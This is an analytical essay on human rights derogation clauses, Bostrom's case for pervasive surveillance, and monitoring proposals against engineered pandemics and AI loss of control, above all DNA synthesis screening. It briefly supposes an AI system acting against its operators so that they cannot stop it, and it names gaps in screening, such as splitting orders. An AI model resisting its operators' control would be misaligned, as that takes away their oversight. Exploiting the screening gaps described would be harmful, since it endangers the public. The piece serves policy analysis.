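# Emergency powers, derogation limits and AI-enabled surveillance to prevent catastrophe

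## Emergency powers and derogation: the basic rules

Emergency powers are powers that a government claims in a crisis but does not have in ordinary times. The period in which it claims them is called a state of emergency. *Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025), the final report of an International Law Association committee, found that over the past three decades governments have declared states of emergency in response to wars, coups, terrorism, organised crime, disasters, epidemics, economic crises and migration. In 2021, 166 of the 180 constitutions in one database had an emergency provision. International human rights law allows governments to use emergency powers under certain conditions.

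Some writers now argue that advances in AI make two catastrophes more likely, and that only pervasive monitoring could prevent them. The first is an AI-assisted biological weapon, meaning a pathogen able to start a pandemic, which a person or small group builds and releases with an AI system's help. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Pervasive monitoring means continuous observation of a whole population, or of everyone who uses a technology, rather than of named suspects. If a government accepts this argument and announces that only pervasive monitoring will work, the legal conditions it must meet depend largely on which of two legal routes it takes. Governments that wanted surveillance powers have mostly taken the route with fewer formalities.

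### The derogation clauses

The three most important treaties here are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty; the European Convention on Human Rights; and the Organization of American States' American Convention on Human Rights. Each has a clause that permits derogation, meaning a declared, temporary suspension of some of a state's duties under the treaty during a public emergency. The clauses are similar, because the drafters of the European one worked from an early draft of the Covenant, but they differ in important details.

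| | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 | American Convention, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | War or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation | War, public danger or other emergency that threatens the state's independence or security |
| Extent | Only what the situation strictly requires | Only what the situation strictly requires | Only what the situation strictly requires, and only for as long as it does |
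| Proclamation at home | Express duty | No express duty | No express duty |
| Notice abroad | At once: rights suspended and reasons; later, the end date | Measures taken and reasons; later, that they have ceased | At once: rights suspended, reasons, and the date set for the end |
| Discrimination | Express ban | No express ban | Express ban |
| Rights beyond suspension | Seven, among them life, freedom from torture, and freedom of thought and religion | Life (except lawful acts of war), freedom from torture and from slavery, no punishment without law | Eleven articles, plus the court guarantees needed to protect them |
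| Is privacy beyond suspension? | No | No | No |

The threshold is high everywhere. The American Convention on Human Rights is worded more loosely, but this matters less than it might because the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reads it together with a strict test of proportionality. Even in a real emergency, a state may take only the measures that the situation strictly requires. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), which the Court's registry prepared and which does not bind its judges, the Court asks, among other things, whether ordinary laws would have sufficed, whether the state used the measure for its stated purpose and whether the measure came with safeguards.

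The European clause does not ban discrimination, but judges have reached much the same result by applying the word "strictly". After the attacks of September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated to detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport. The Court held that the situation did not strictly require the measure, because British citizens who posed the same kind of threat stayed free. Monitoring that covers everyone passes this test as written, but could still fail if it is applied unequally. When the de facto authorities in Honduras imposed a curfew in 2009, they enforced it against some people and let others move about, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights called the enforcement discriminatory.

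Unlike notification, proclamation is meant to tell the population that the rules have changed. Only the Covenant expressly requires it, but Article 15 also obliges a derogating state to respect its other duties under international law, so applicants can raise the lack of a proclamation in Strasbourg too. In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993), the applicants argued that Britain had never officially proclaimed its emergency. The Court found that the Home Secretary's statement to the House of Commons was well in keeping with the idea of a proclamation.

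A state notifies the other parties to the treaty of a derogation, usually by sending the relevant secretary general a letter with the emergency laws attached. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, instructs states to name the rights and the territory that a derogation covers. Without an official and public notice, Article 15 does not apply, and the state must answer for its measures as if there were no derogation. Notification must also be prompt. Twelve days after the measures took effect was soon enough in a case against Ireland, but the European Commission of Human Rights found three months too long in a case against Britain.

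Notification is laxer in practice than this suggests. Binder and colleagues describe notices that arrive weeks or months late and contain too little detail. Of the ten states that derogated from the American Convention over COVID-19, only four also notified the UN. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted Turkish notices that did not list the articles Turkey was derogating from, because neither party had objected.

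A derogation must also end. Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment no. 29* (2001), the "predominant objective" of any state that derogates must be to return to normality, with full respect for the Covenant. The European Court of Human Rights has inferred from Article 15 that states must constantly review whether emergency measures are needed. However, it has never expressly required that an emergency be temporary, and some emergencies have lasted for decades.

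### Suspending privacy and limiting it

Privacy appears on none of the three lists of protected rights, so a government may suspend it. In March 2022, for example, El Salvador declared a state of emergency against criminal gangs, notified the UN, and allowed private communications to be intercepted without a judge's order. But the Human Rights Committee holds that the right to an effective remedy is inherent in the Covenant as a whole and that no state may derogate from it. On that reading, a government that suspended privacy would still have to leave people some way to complain.

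Usually, though, a government does not need to suspend the right to privacy, because it can limit it. A limitation is a restriction of a right that a treaty or constitution allows even without an emergency. Article 8 of the European Convention protects private life and correspondence, but its second paragraph permits interference that has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society" for aims that include national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of health. Preventing either of the feared catastrophes clearly falls within these aims. The American Convention lists similar aims for limiting assembly, association and movement, but for privacy it has no such list and simply forbids "arbitrary or abusive interference".

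Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, set out the conditions for limiting a right in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018). A limitation must be necessary, restrict the right as little as possible, be proportionate to a clearly stated objective, and neither discriminate nor conflict with other fundamental rights. These conditions overlap heavily with the proportionality test that courts apply to derogations.

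A state may derogate from a treaty only where the restrictions the treaty normally permits are plainly inadequate. The European Court likewise first asks whether an ordinary article of the Convention allows the measure, and considers the derogation only if the answer is no. Several European governments considered whether they needed to derogate during the pandemic. Lithuania concluded that the limitation clauses were sufficient for its measures of March to June 2020. Belgium reached the same conclusion about its restrictions on assembly, movement and education.

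Two British cases about Northern Ireland come close to a controlled test of what a derogation changes. In *Brogan* (1988), with no derogation in force, the Court held that Britain had violated the Convention by failing to bring detained terrorism suspects promptly before a judge. Britain then derogated, and in *Brannigan and McBride* (1993) the Court accepted a similar failure as a proportionate response to the emergency.

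That advantage seems to have shrunk. Binder and colleagues report that neither the Human Rights Committee nor the Inter-American Court has ever found a measure justified under an emergency clause, and that the European Court has grown stricter with derogating states. They conclude that a notice of derogation now changes the outcome in a rather narrow range of European cases. A government that derogates to authorise surveillance therefore takes on publicity and paperwork, and may gain little extra freedom in court.

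Most mass surveillance has therefore relied on ordinary limitation of rights. Britain derogated in 2001 over detention, but defended its bulk interception of communications as a lawful limitation of privacy. In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court judged that programme under Article 8, with no derogation involved. Ní Aoláin describes a similar pattern in counter-terrorism law more broadly, in which states now legislate mostly through ordinary statutes, rely too heavily on limitation clauses, and in many cases no longer derogate even when their measures amount to suspending rights.

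The duties to declare an emergency, notify other states and announce its end apply only when a state derogates, so they have never applied to most mass surveillance. A state that monitors its whole population under an ordinary statute does not have to notify a secretary general, and it does not have to set an end date for the monitoring unless its own legislature requires one.

Such surveillance is still regulated. A state that has not derogated cannot claim the leeway that derogation gives, so Binder and colleagues argue that it must meet a standard of necessity and proportionality at least as strict as a derogating state's, and possibly stricter. Judges may even read a time limit into that standard. But courts rule on proportionality after the fact and only if somebody brings a case, whereas a derogating state is meant to give notice promptly, whether or not anyone complains.

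Ní Aoláin argues that the law already obliges states to derogate under certain conditions, including when counter-terrorism laws work as a hidden emergency, because failure to derogate leaves "grey zones" open to abuse. Binder and colleagues disagree. The treaties say that states "may" derogate and refer to a "right of derogation", and Binder and colleagues read the duty to notify as binding only a state that wants to use that right. The treaty text and state practice both support their view. Ní Aoláin's position is better read as a proposal for what the law should be, and it is persuasive for covert surveillance.

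### Declared, notified and de facto emergencies

Binder and colleagues sort emergencies by how openly a government acknowledges them. In a declared and notified emergency, the government proclaims the emergency at home and sends notice abroad of a derogation. In a declared emergency without notification, it proclaims the emergency but sends no notice, and its treaty duties stay fully in force. In a de facto emergency, it uses exceptional powers without a declaration. All three types occurred during COVID-19, though governments faced largely the same threat. While 107 states declared an emergency at home, only 31 notified a treaty body, and others took emergency measures without declaring anything.

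De facto emergencies are the hardest to recognise, and the committee suggests several signs. One is that the authorities keep emergency powers after a declared emergency has lapsed. Nigeria's House of Representatives refused in November 2014 to extend the emergency in three north-eastern states, but the US State Department reported that the lapse had "little to no effect" on daily operations there. Another sign is that a government denies an obvious emergency. Russia did this during the second Chechen war, which it fought under its laws on defence and terrorism without notifying any derogation.

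For monitoring, the most relevant sign of an undeclared emergency is a legislature writing emergency powers into ordinary law. West Germany changed its code of criminal procedure in the 1970s in response to left-wing terrorism, but never formally declared an emergency. Ní Aoláin would judge such laws by their scope, their impact and how far they restrict rights, whatever the legislature calls them. A statute that placed every user of a technology under continuous observation because one of them might cause a catastrophe would be a strong candidate for an emergency law by these criteria.

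It is hard to say whether declaring an emergency protects people better than relying on ordinary restrictions. A declaration can make courts and legislatures less critical of the executive, which scholars call a rally-around-the-flag effect. Early in the pandemic, the Human Rights Committee preferred that states manage with ordinary restrictions. Some threats also have no clear end, so a flexible test of proportionality suits them better than a switch between normal times and emergency. But Binder and colleagues think the main benefit of declaring and notifying may be procedural, because outsiders then know that something exceptional is under way and can watch it. That benefit should matter more for monitoring than for most emergency measures, since people have no way of noticing an automated search of their messages as they would a curfew.

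### Statutory derogation and the American exception

Lawyers also speak of a "statutory derogation", which is an exception written into ordinary law. The two kinds of derogation are easy to confuse in debates about surveillance. In 2021 the European Union adopted a regulation that exempted message services from some EU confidentiality rules so that they could keep scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material. Officials and campaigners called it a derogation, but it required neither a threat to the life of a nation nor notice to the Council of Europe, and the EU's legislators chose its time limit themselves.

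The United States fits the treaty model poorly. Its constitution has no general emergency clause, though it allows the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, in cases of rebellion or invasion. Other constitutional rights stay in force, but Binder and colleagues note that an emergency may still justify restricting some of them under the ordinary tests. The exceptional powers come from statutes. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency can use powers that Congress has granted in other laws for emergencies. President Trump did this in 2019 to divert billions of dollars to a wall on the Mexican border.

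The United States is a party to the Covenant, including Article 4, but it never ratified the American Convention. In an American court, a challenge to pervasive monitoring would depend on whether a statute authorised the programme and whether it was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The government could argue that the danger made the search reasonable, but it could not suspend the amendment by declaring an emergency.

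## The argument for watching everyone

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, made the best-known argument that a danger could be grave enough to justify watching everyone in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper is mostly about technology in general and discusses AI mainly as the tool that would make the surveillance affordable.

### The urn and the default condition

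Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means killing at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. That death toll would be more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars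 and the Spanish flu combined.

The default condition has three parts:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even where more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose the act.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
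3. People's motives are diverse. Many people act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen defines a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain such capabilities, even if it stays semi-anarchic. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume a friendly world without arguing for it. No experiment can settle in advance which hypothesis is true, since both cover every technology anyone might ever invent. Expert intuition is also a poor guide. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval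 Academy, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. Watching individuals is a good answer to only one of them.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Yes; this is the main case for it |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors, mostly states, have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon | Doubtful; stronger control at home could even make war between states worse |
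| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Seldom; the authorities can usually penalise people afterwards |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A technology carries a hidden risk | No; there is no plot to discover |

An AI-assisted pandemic weapon would be a Type 1 vulnerability. Loss of control over AI fits that type less well. In a note, Bostrom suggests that the race to build superintelligent machines could be a Type 2a vulnerability, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI system before it is safe and losing to a less careful rival. Watching the general public would not change that choice. Loss of control would become a Type 1 problem only if a dangerous system were so cheap that individuals could build or run it themselves.

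### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way.

Secrecy would fail first, because Szilard could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. If the government confiscated glass and batteries, it would be too late to collect every piece, and some people would hide theirs. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would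 then destroy many cities.

In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, and the authorities may summarily execute anyone who owns banned materials. They enforce the ban with paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Society ends up with pervasive surveillance anyway, but only after the catastrophe and in a brutal form.

The more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still count as a black ball. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Pandemic weapons are therefore the most serious case for the argument, because one successful attack anywhere is enough to cause that collapse.

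### From easy destruction to preventive policing

Bostrom argues for surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails because others can rediscover a dangerous idea. Controlling materials works only while a necessary ingredient is scarce. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught or killed. Halting technological development altogether would require nearly everyone in the world to stop inventing, and Bostrom considers permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe.

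Reducing the number of would-be destroyers would also lower the risk only slightly. Bostrom suggests that halving this apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people a catastrophe would take. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, ten million or everyone alive, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. There are roughly four such steps between a million people and the whole of humanity. Halving the residual amounts to about 0.3 of a step (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so it would avert catastrophe in about 0.3/4, or 7.5 per cent, of cases.

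The remaining option is for states to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Whether states could intercept them depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from lawful activity. Bostrom raises these questions but does not work through them for any real weapon. He judges only that a state that made full use of existing technology could plausibly deal with a considerable share of Type 1 cases.

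Policing within one country would not be enough against a pandemic weapon. Bostrom writes that if a single malicious use could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to go without continuous surveillance or an equally reliable safeguard, even if its constitution protected privacy. He likens such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. His argument goes well beyond the derogation clauses, which only permit a government to suspend privacy, because it would let other states demand that the government do so.

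### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from a prison design in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.

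The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to give a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest people who ignore repeated warnings. Wearers may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and other people monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymised feed first, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it warrants investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how a government might use such a system.

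Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the annual cost per person fell to around $140. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption, and Bostrom does not estimate what the system would have cost in 2019 or split the figure between devices, data and staff. The trend since then favours this assumption. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian government, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustaining mass surveillance.

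Bostrom adds that the system, at $140 a head, would plausibly pay for itself because governments would spend less on police, courts and prisons. But most of that saving would disappear if the law let police use the tags only against preparations for mass killing, and not against ordinary crime. A government therefore probably could not promise voters a system that was both cheap and narrow.

### Why the monitoring would have to come first

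Bostrom doubts that a government would have time to build a system like the panopticon if it waited until a particular danger came into view. Building the system would take many years, on top of the time needed to win political support, while the warning could be very short. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. In a bad case, the authorities would have only hours or days, so the system would need to exist before the dangerous technology did.

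Bostrom's panopticon is hard to reconcile with the rules on derogation, which assume a present threat and an eventual return to normality. Surveillance would start before anyone could identify the threat. It might also never end, because on Bostrom's account a vulnerability closes only when protection becomes affordable or the dangerous technology is lost, and neither may happen. A government that accepted this reasoning would be proposing a permanent change to ordinary law, even if it called it an emergency measure.

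As a compromise, Bostrom suggests building the system in advance but holding most of its powers in reserve. A legislature might authorise construction by ordinary statute and require a declared emergency before anyone switched the system on. That would fit the law better, but parliament or a court would have only hours to decide, and people would already need to be wearing the tags.

A surveillance system on standby has its own dangers, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities activate only by warrant. Officials might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to dismantle and would be a powerful tool for anyone who later wanted to misuse them.

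Bostrom's proposed safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to such a design, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by taking the place of a worse one begun in a panic. This argument has some merit. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. But a frightened government could also seize the system its careful predecessors had built, without waiting years for a new one.

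### What Bostrom concludes

Many readers have taken this as a recommendation. In April 2019 Bostrom discussed the idea in a TED talk, *How civilization could destroy itself*, and Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reported it under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Bostrom told the newspaper that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Instead it observes that a general ability to protect civilisation from black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and better ways to solve the worst global coordination problems. He also acknowledged "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

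Bostrom concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The likelier the vulnerable world hypothesis is, the stronger this reason becomes, in rough proportion. Against it, he lists the help that surveillance could give to despots, the pressure on people with unpopular beliefs, and the danger that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. He explicitly declines to judge the overall balance.

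The misreading is understandable, because Bostrom writes in the list of policy implications at the head of the paper that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction. The word "general" qualifies this claim, since he means protection against weapons of this kind that nobody has yet thought of. He accepts that narrower measures give partial protection against foreseeable dangers, and he suggests that it might be prudent to start with them.

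### How many people want mass death?

Very few people want to kill millions, and fewer still want to end civilisation. Most terrorists have political aims that universal destruction would defeat, so governments can sometimes deter them or bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and may be less competent. A person needs knowledge and means as well as motive, and nobody has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom describes.

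Bostrom replies that even a tiny fraction of a large population is many people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them. By assumption, a Type 1 technology also gives nearly everyone the means to cause catastrophe, so lack of motive is the only barrier left.

That answers the objection for a world in which mass destruction is easy, but it does not show that such a world is near. The absence of a catastrophe so far suggests that the means are still hard to obtain, that would-be attackers are incompetent, or that ordinary policing works better than Bostrom's account implies. Any of these explanations would weaken the case for monitoring everyone now.

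### Better defences

Many dangerous technologies have more than one possible remedy. Fast vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems might each stop an engineered pandemic without anyone watching the population. If research can eventually find a defense against every weapon, faster research might even be safer, because it would find those defenses sooner.

Broader research lowers the risk only slightly in a simple model. In the model, an urn holds 100 balls, including one weapon and its only antidote. If inventors draw one ball at a time, the weapon comes out first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the weapon comes out first in about 45 per cent of cases, and the two come out together in about 9 per cent.

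The model also understates the risk, because it assumes a weapon is harmless if an antidote arrives at the same time. An attacker has to release a pathogen only once, while health authorities would have to get a vaccine to most of the world. Bostrom therefore favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as outbreak monitoring and air filtration. He thinks this will not be enough where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon. In a later UnHerd interview, *How AI will lead to tyranny* (2023), he said he would like advanced AI to arrive before any radical biotech revolution, because a civilisation that survived the arrival of AI could probably use it to handle the biological risks.

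One can also reply that a pathogen that masks and vaccines could contain is, by definition, not a black ball. This is correct, but a government relying on the argument would still have to show that a real pathogen, or a class of them, would defeat every defence the government could put in place in time.

### Restricting the dangerous technology

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that restrictions can work when a weapon depends on something scarce. Nielsen recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb needed little more than plutonium oxide, high explosives and a few things from a hardware store. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no other group is believed to have had one. Governments achieved this largely through treaties and control of materials, without watching everyone on earth.

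For biology, Bostrom lists comparable steps: licences for amateur work, background checks in some laboratories, and DNA synthesis sold as a service by a few closely monitored providers. For several years, making a new biological weapon might require specialist skills and equipment, so screening staff at the relevant laboratories could reduce the risk in the meantime. But he worries that such measures cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while, because they fail once the ingredients are widely available. An attacker could also look for a country with laxer rules. Existing controls concentrate on samples of dangerous organisms, although information is increasingly the greater concern. The value of these measures against an AI-assisted weapon therefore depends largely on whether the attacker still needs a supplier or AI company that can refuse to help.

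The astronomer Milan Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes intervening earlier still, by mapping possible technologies to show which would be catastrophic, so that people could avoid developing them. He compares the mapmaker to a good car mechanic, who can tell which groups of parts are likely to fail without a full description of every part. But a good map would also help anyone looking for a catastrophic technology. Nielsen observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-seeking people to found what became the leading AI companies. The most useful parts of the map would therefore probably have to stay secret.

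### Permanent tyranny as a catastrophe

In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom said that a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia that you could never overthrow" could count as an existential catastrophe if it were bad enough. Governments have been able to collect private communications for decades, but they needed analysts to read them. AI could assess every citizen's political opinions at once and tailor propaganda to each person. A powerful enough regime might then make itself impossible to overthrow.

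In 2019 Bostrom deliberately set the threshold for devastation below existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Humanity might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, but by definition it would not recover from a permanent tyranny. A monitoring system could therefore prevent the lesser disaster while making the greater one more likely. Bostrom writes that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, but he puts no numbers on either risk, so his argument alone cannot show that the system would make the world safer.

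The added risk may be large. A world authority could prevent catastrophes only while it held power, so it would be tempted to treat opposition as a danger to humanity. It might suppress new technologies that threatened its position, including some that would protect people. It would also want the most powerful weapons and AI systems for itself, and Bostrom mentions that a global institution could keep a nuclear arsenal. If a small group captured the authority, no outside state would be left to resist. Some people would accept intense monitoring for a limited dangerous period, but they would need a dependable way to end the monitoring, and Bostrom's paper does not supply one.

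Ćirković adds that surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. Creeping totalitarianism would radicalise more people, whose existence would then seem to justify more surveillance. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence for a claim about terrorism, and Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning implies that doubling the apocalyptic residual would raise Type 1 risk only modestly. The effect would do most harm under a system intrusive enough to make enemies but too unreliable to catch them. Ćirković concedes in a note that something like the panopticon might be necessary if humanity is unlucky.

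Nielsen doubts that any benefit would justify the panopticon and suspects that there are alternatives, though he does not describe them. He asks whether designers could create "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and still protect liberty. He is encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet large technology companies and America's National Security Agency seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. He also sees obvious room for improvement, because most surveillance bodies operate with little outside oversight. But these organisations work in countries with courts, elections and a press, so their restraint is poor evidence of how a world authority would behave if it could watch those institutions too.

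## Monitoring proposed against engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI

Bostrom's panopticon remains a thought experiment, but governments, companies and researchers have proposed narrower kinds of monitoring, and much of this already exists. Some schemes only check who buys a particular product. Others monitor what people type to an AI model, or would control what scientists may study.

None of the schemes now running depends on a declared emergency, so the duties that come with derogation do not apply. The American rules on synthetic DNA are a condition of research funding, AI companies scan conversations under their own terms of service, and health agencies sample sewage as part of ordinary public health work.

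### Orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories have bought made-to-order DNA for decades. A customer sends a sequence over the internet, and the supplier manufactures it. A skilled buyer can join the pieces into genes, or even the complete genome of a virus. An AI model might help someone choose or design a dangerous sequence, but that person still needs the physical DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that researchers still regard obtaining DNA as the key step at which to intercept misuse.

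To screen an order, the supplier compares it with a list of "sequences of concern", meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also verifies the customer's identity and checks whether they have a legitimate use for the product.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA long screened orders voluntarily, if at all. In 2006 one supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting. Larger companies later agreed on common procedures through an industry consortium, and the US government issued non-binding guidance in 2010. Screening remained patchy. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 suppliers, 36 of which shipped them. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) notes that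 only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must use certified suppliers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, as well as benchtop synthesisers, the machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

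Police can learn of a flagged order quickly because the companies that run the screening software will report it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers will also report any concern they cannot resolve. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

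The people monitored are a small, mostly professional group, and they disclose what they order and why. This is a modest intrusion by the standards of surveillance law. But the eight-year retention period is a minimum, so an innocent scientist's flagged order could stay on file for much longer.

Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but other biosecurity experts interviewed by *Science* listed gaps (summarised in Chinese in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that an attacker could buy many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. The policy requires new benchtop machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, but for machines already in laboratories, it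 only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins.

The policy's largest gap is private buyers. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also depends on continued support from the administration in office, and NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

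Congress could close much of this gap but has not. In July 2026, the House passed a bill supporting voluntary standards for DNA screening. The House Science Committee's summary, *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would go further. So would a House bill that the tracking site PolicySoup, in *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), lists as introduced in August and still in committee. Both lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI is already urging the next Congress to pass a merged version.

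The Senate bill would cover every supplier that sells to people in the United States, whoever pays. Companies would submit information about suspicious orders, in a form that protects privacy, to a shared system that could detect orders split between suppliers. Inspectors would place fake dangerous orders at random intervals to test compliance. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. The bill describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a broader biosecurity strategy, yet it has no expiry date. It relies instead on a review of the rules at least every two years and an annual report to Congress.

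The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in screening because a check at the DNA supplier makes a failure of their own safeguards less dangerous.

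The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global annual revenue. The EU could adopt the proposal in 2027. Britain has published voluntary guidance. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national policy, though some of its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium. Mehta and Hopkins calculate that a rule covering all sales to American customers might reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep those customers.

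AI may also weaken the screening itself. Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies built around lists of known threats could quickly become obsolete as AI tools make it easier to generate sequences that evade those lists. Screeners would then have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, which is much harder than finding a match.

### Chips and data centres

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. These chips and data centres, which AI researchers call compute, are much easier to find than a small laboratory.

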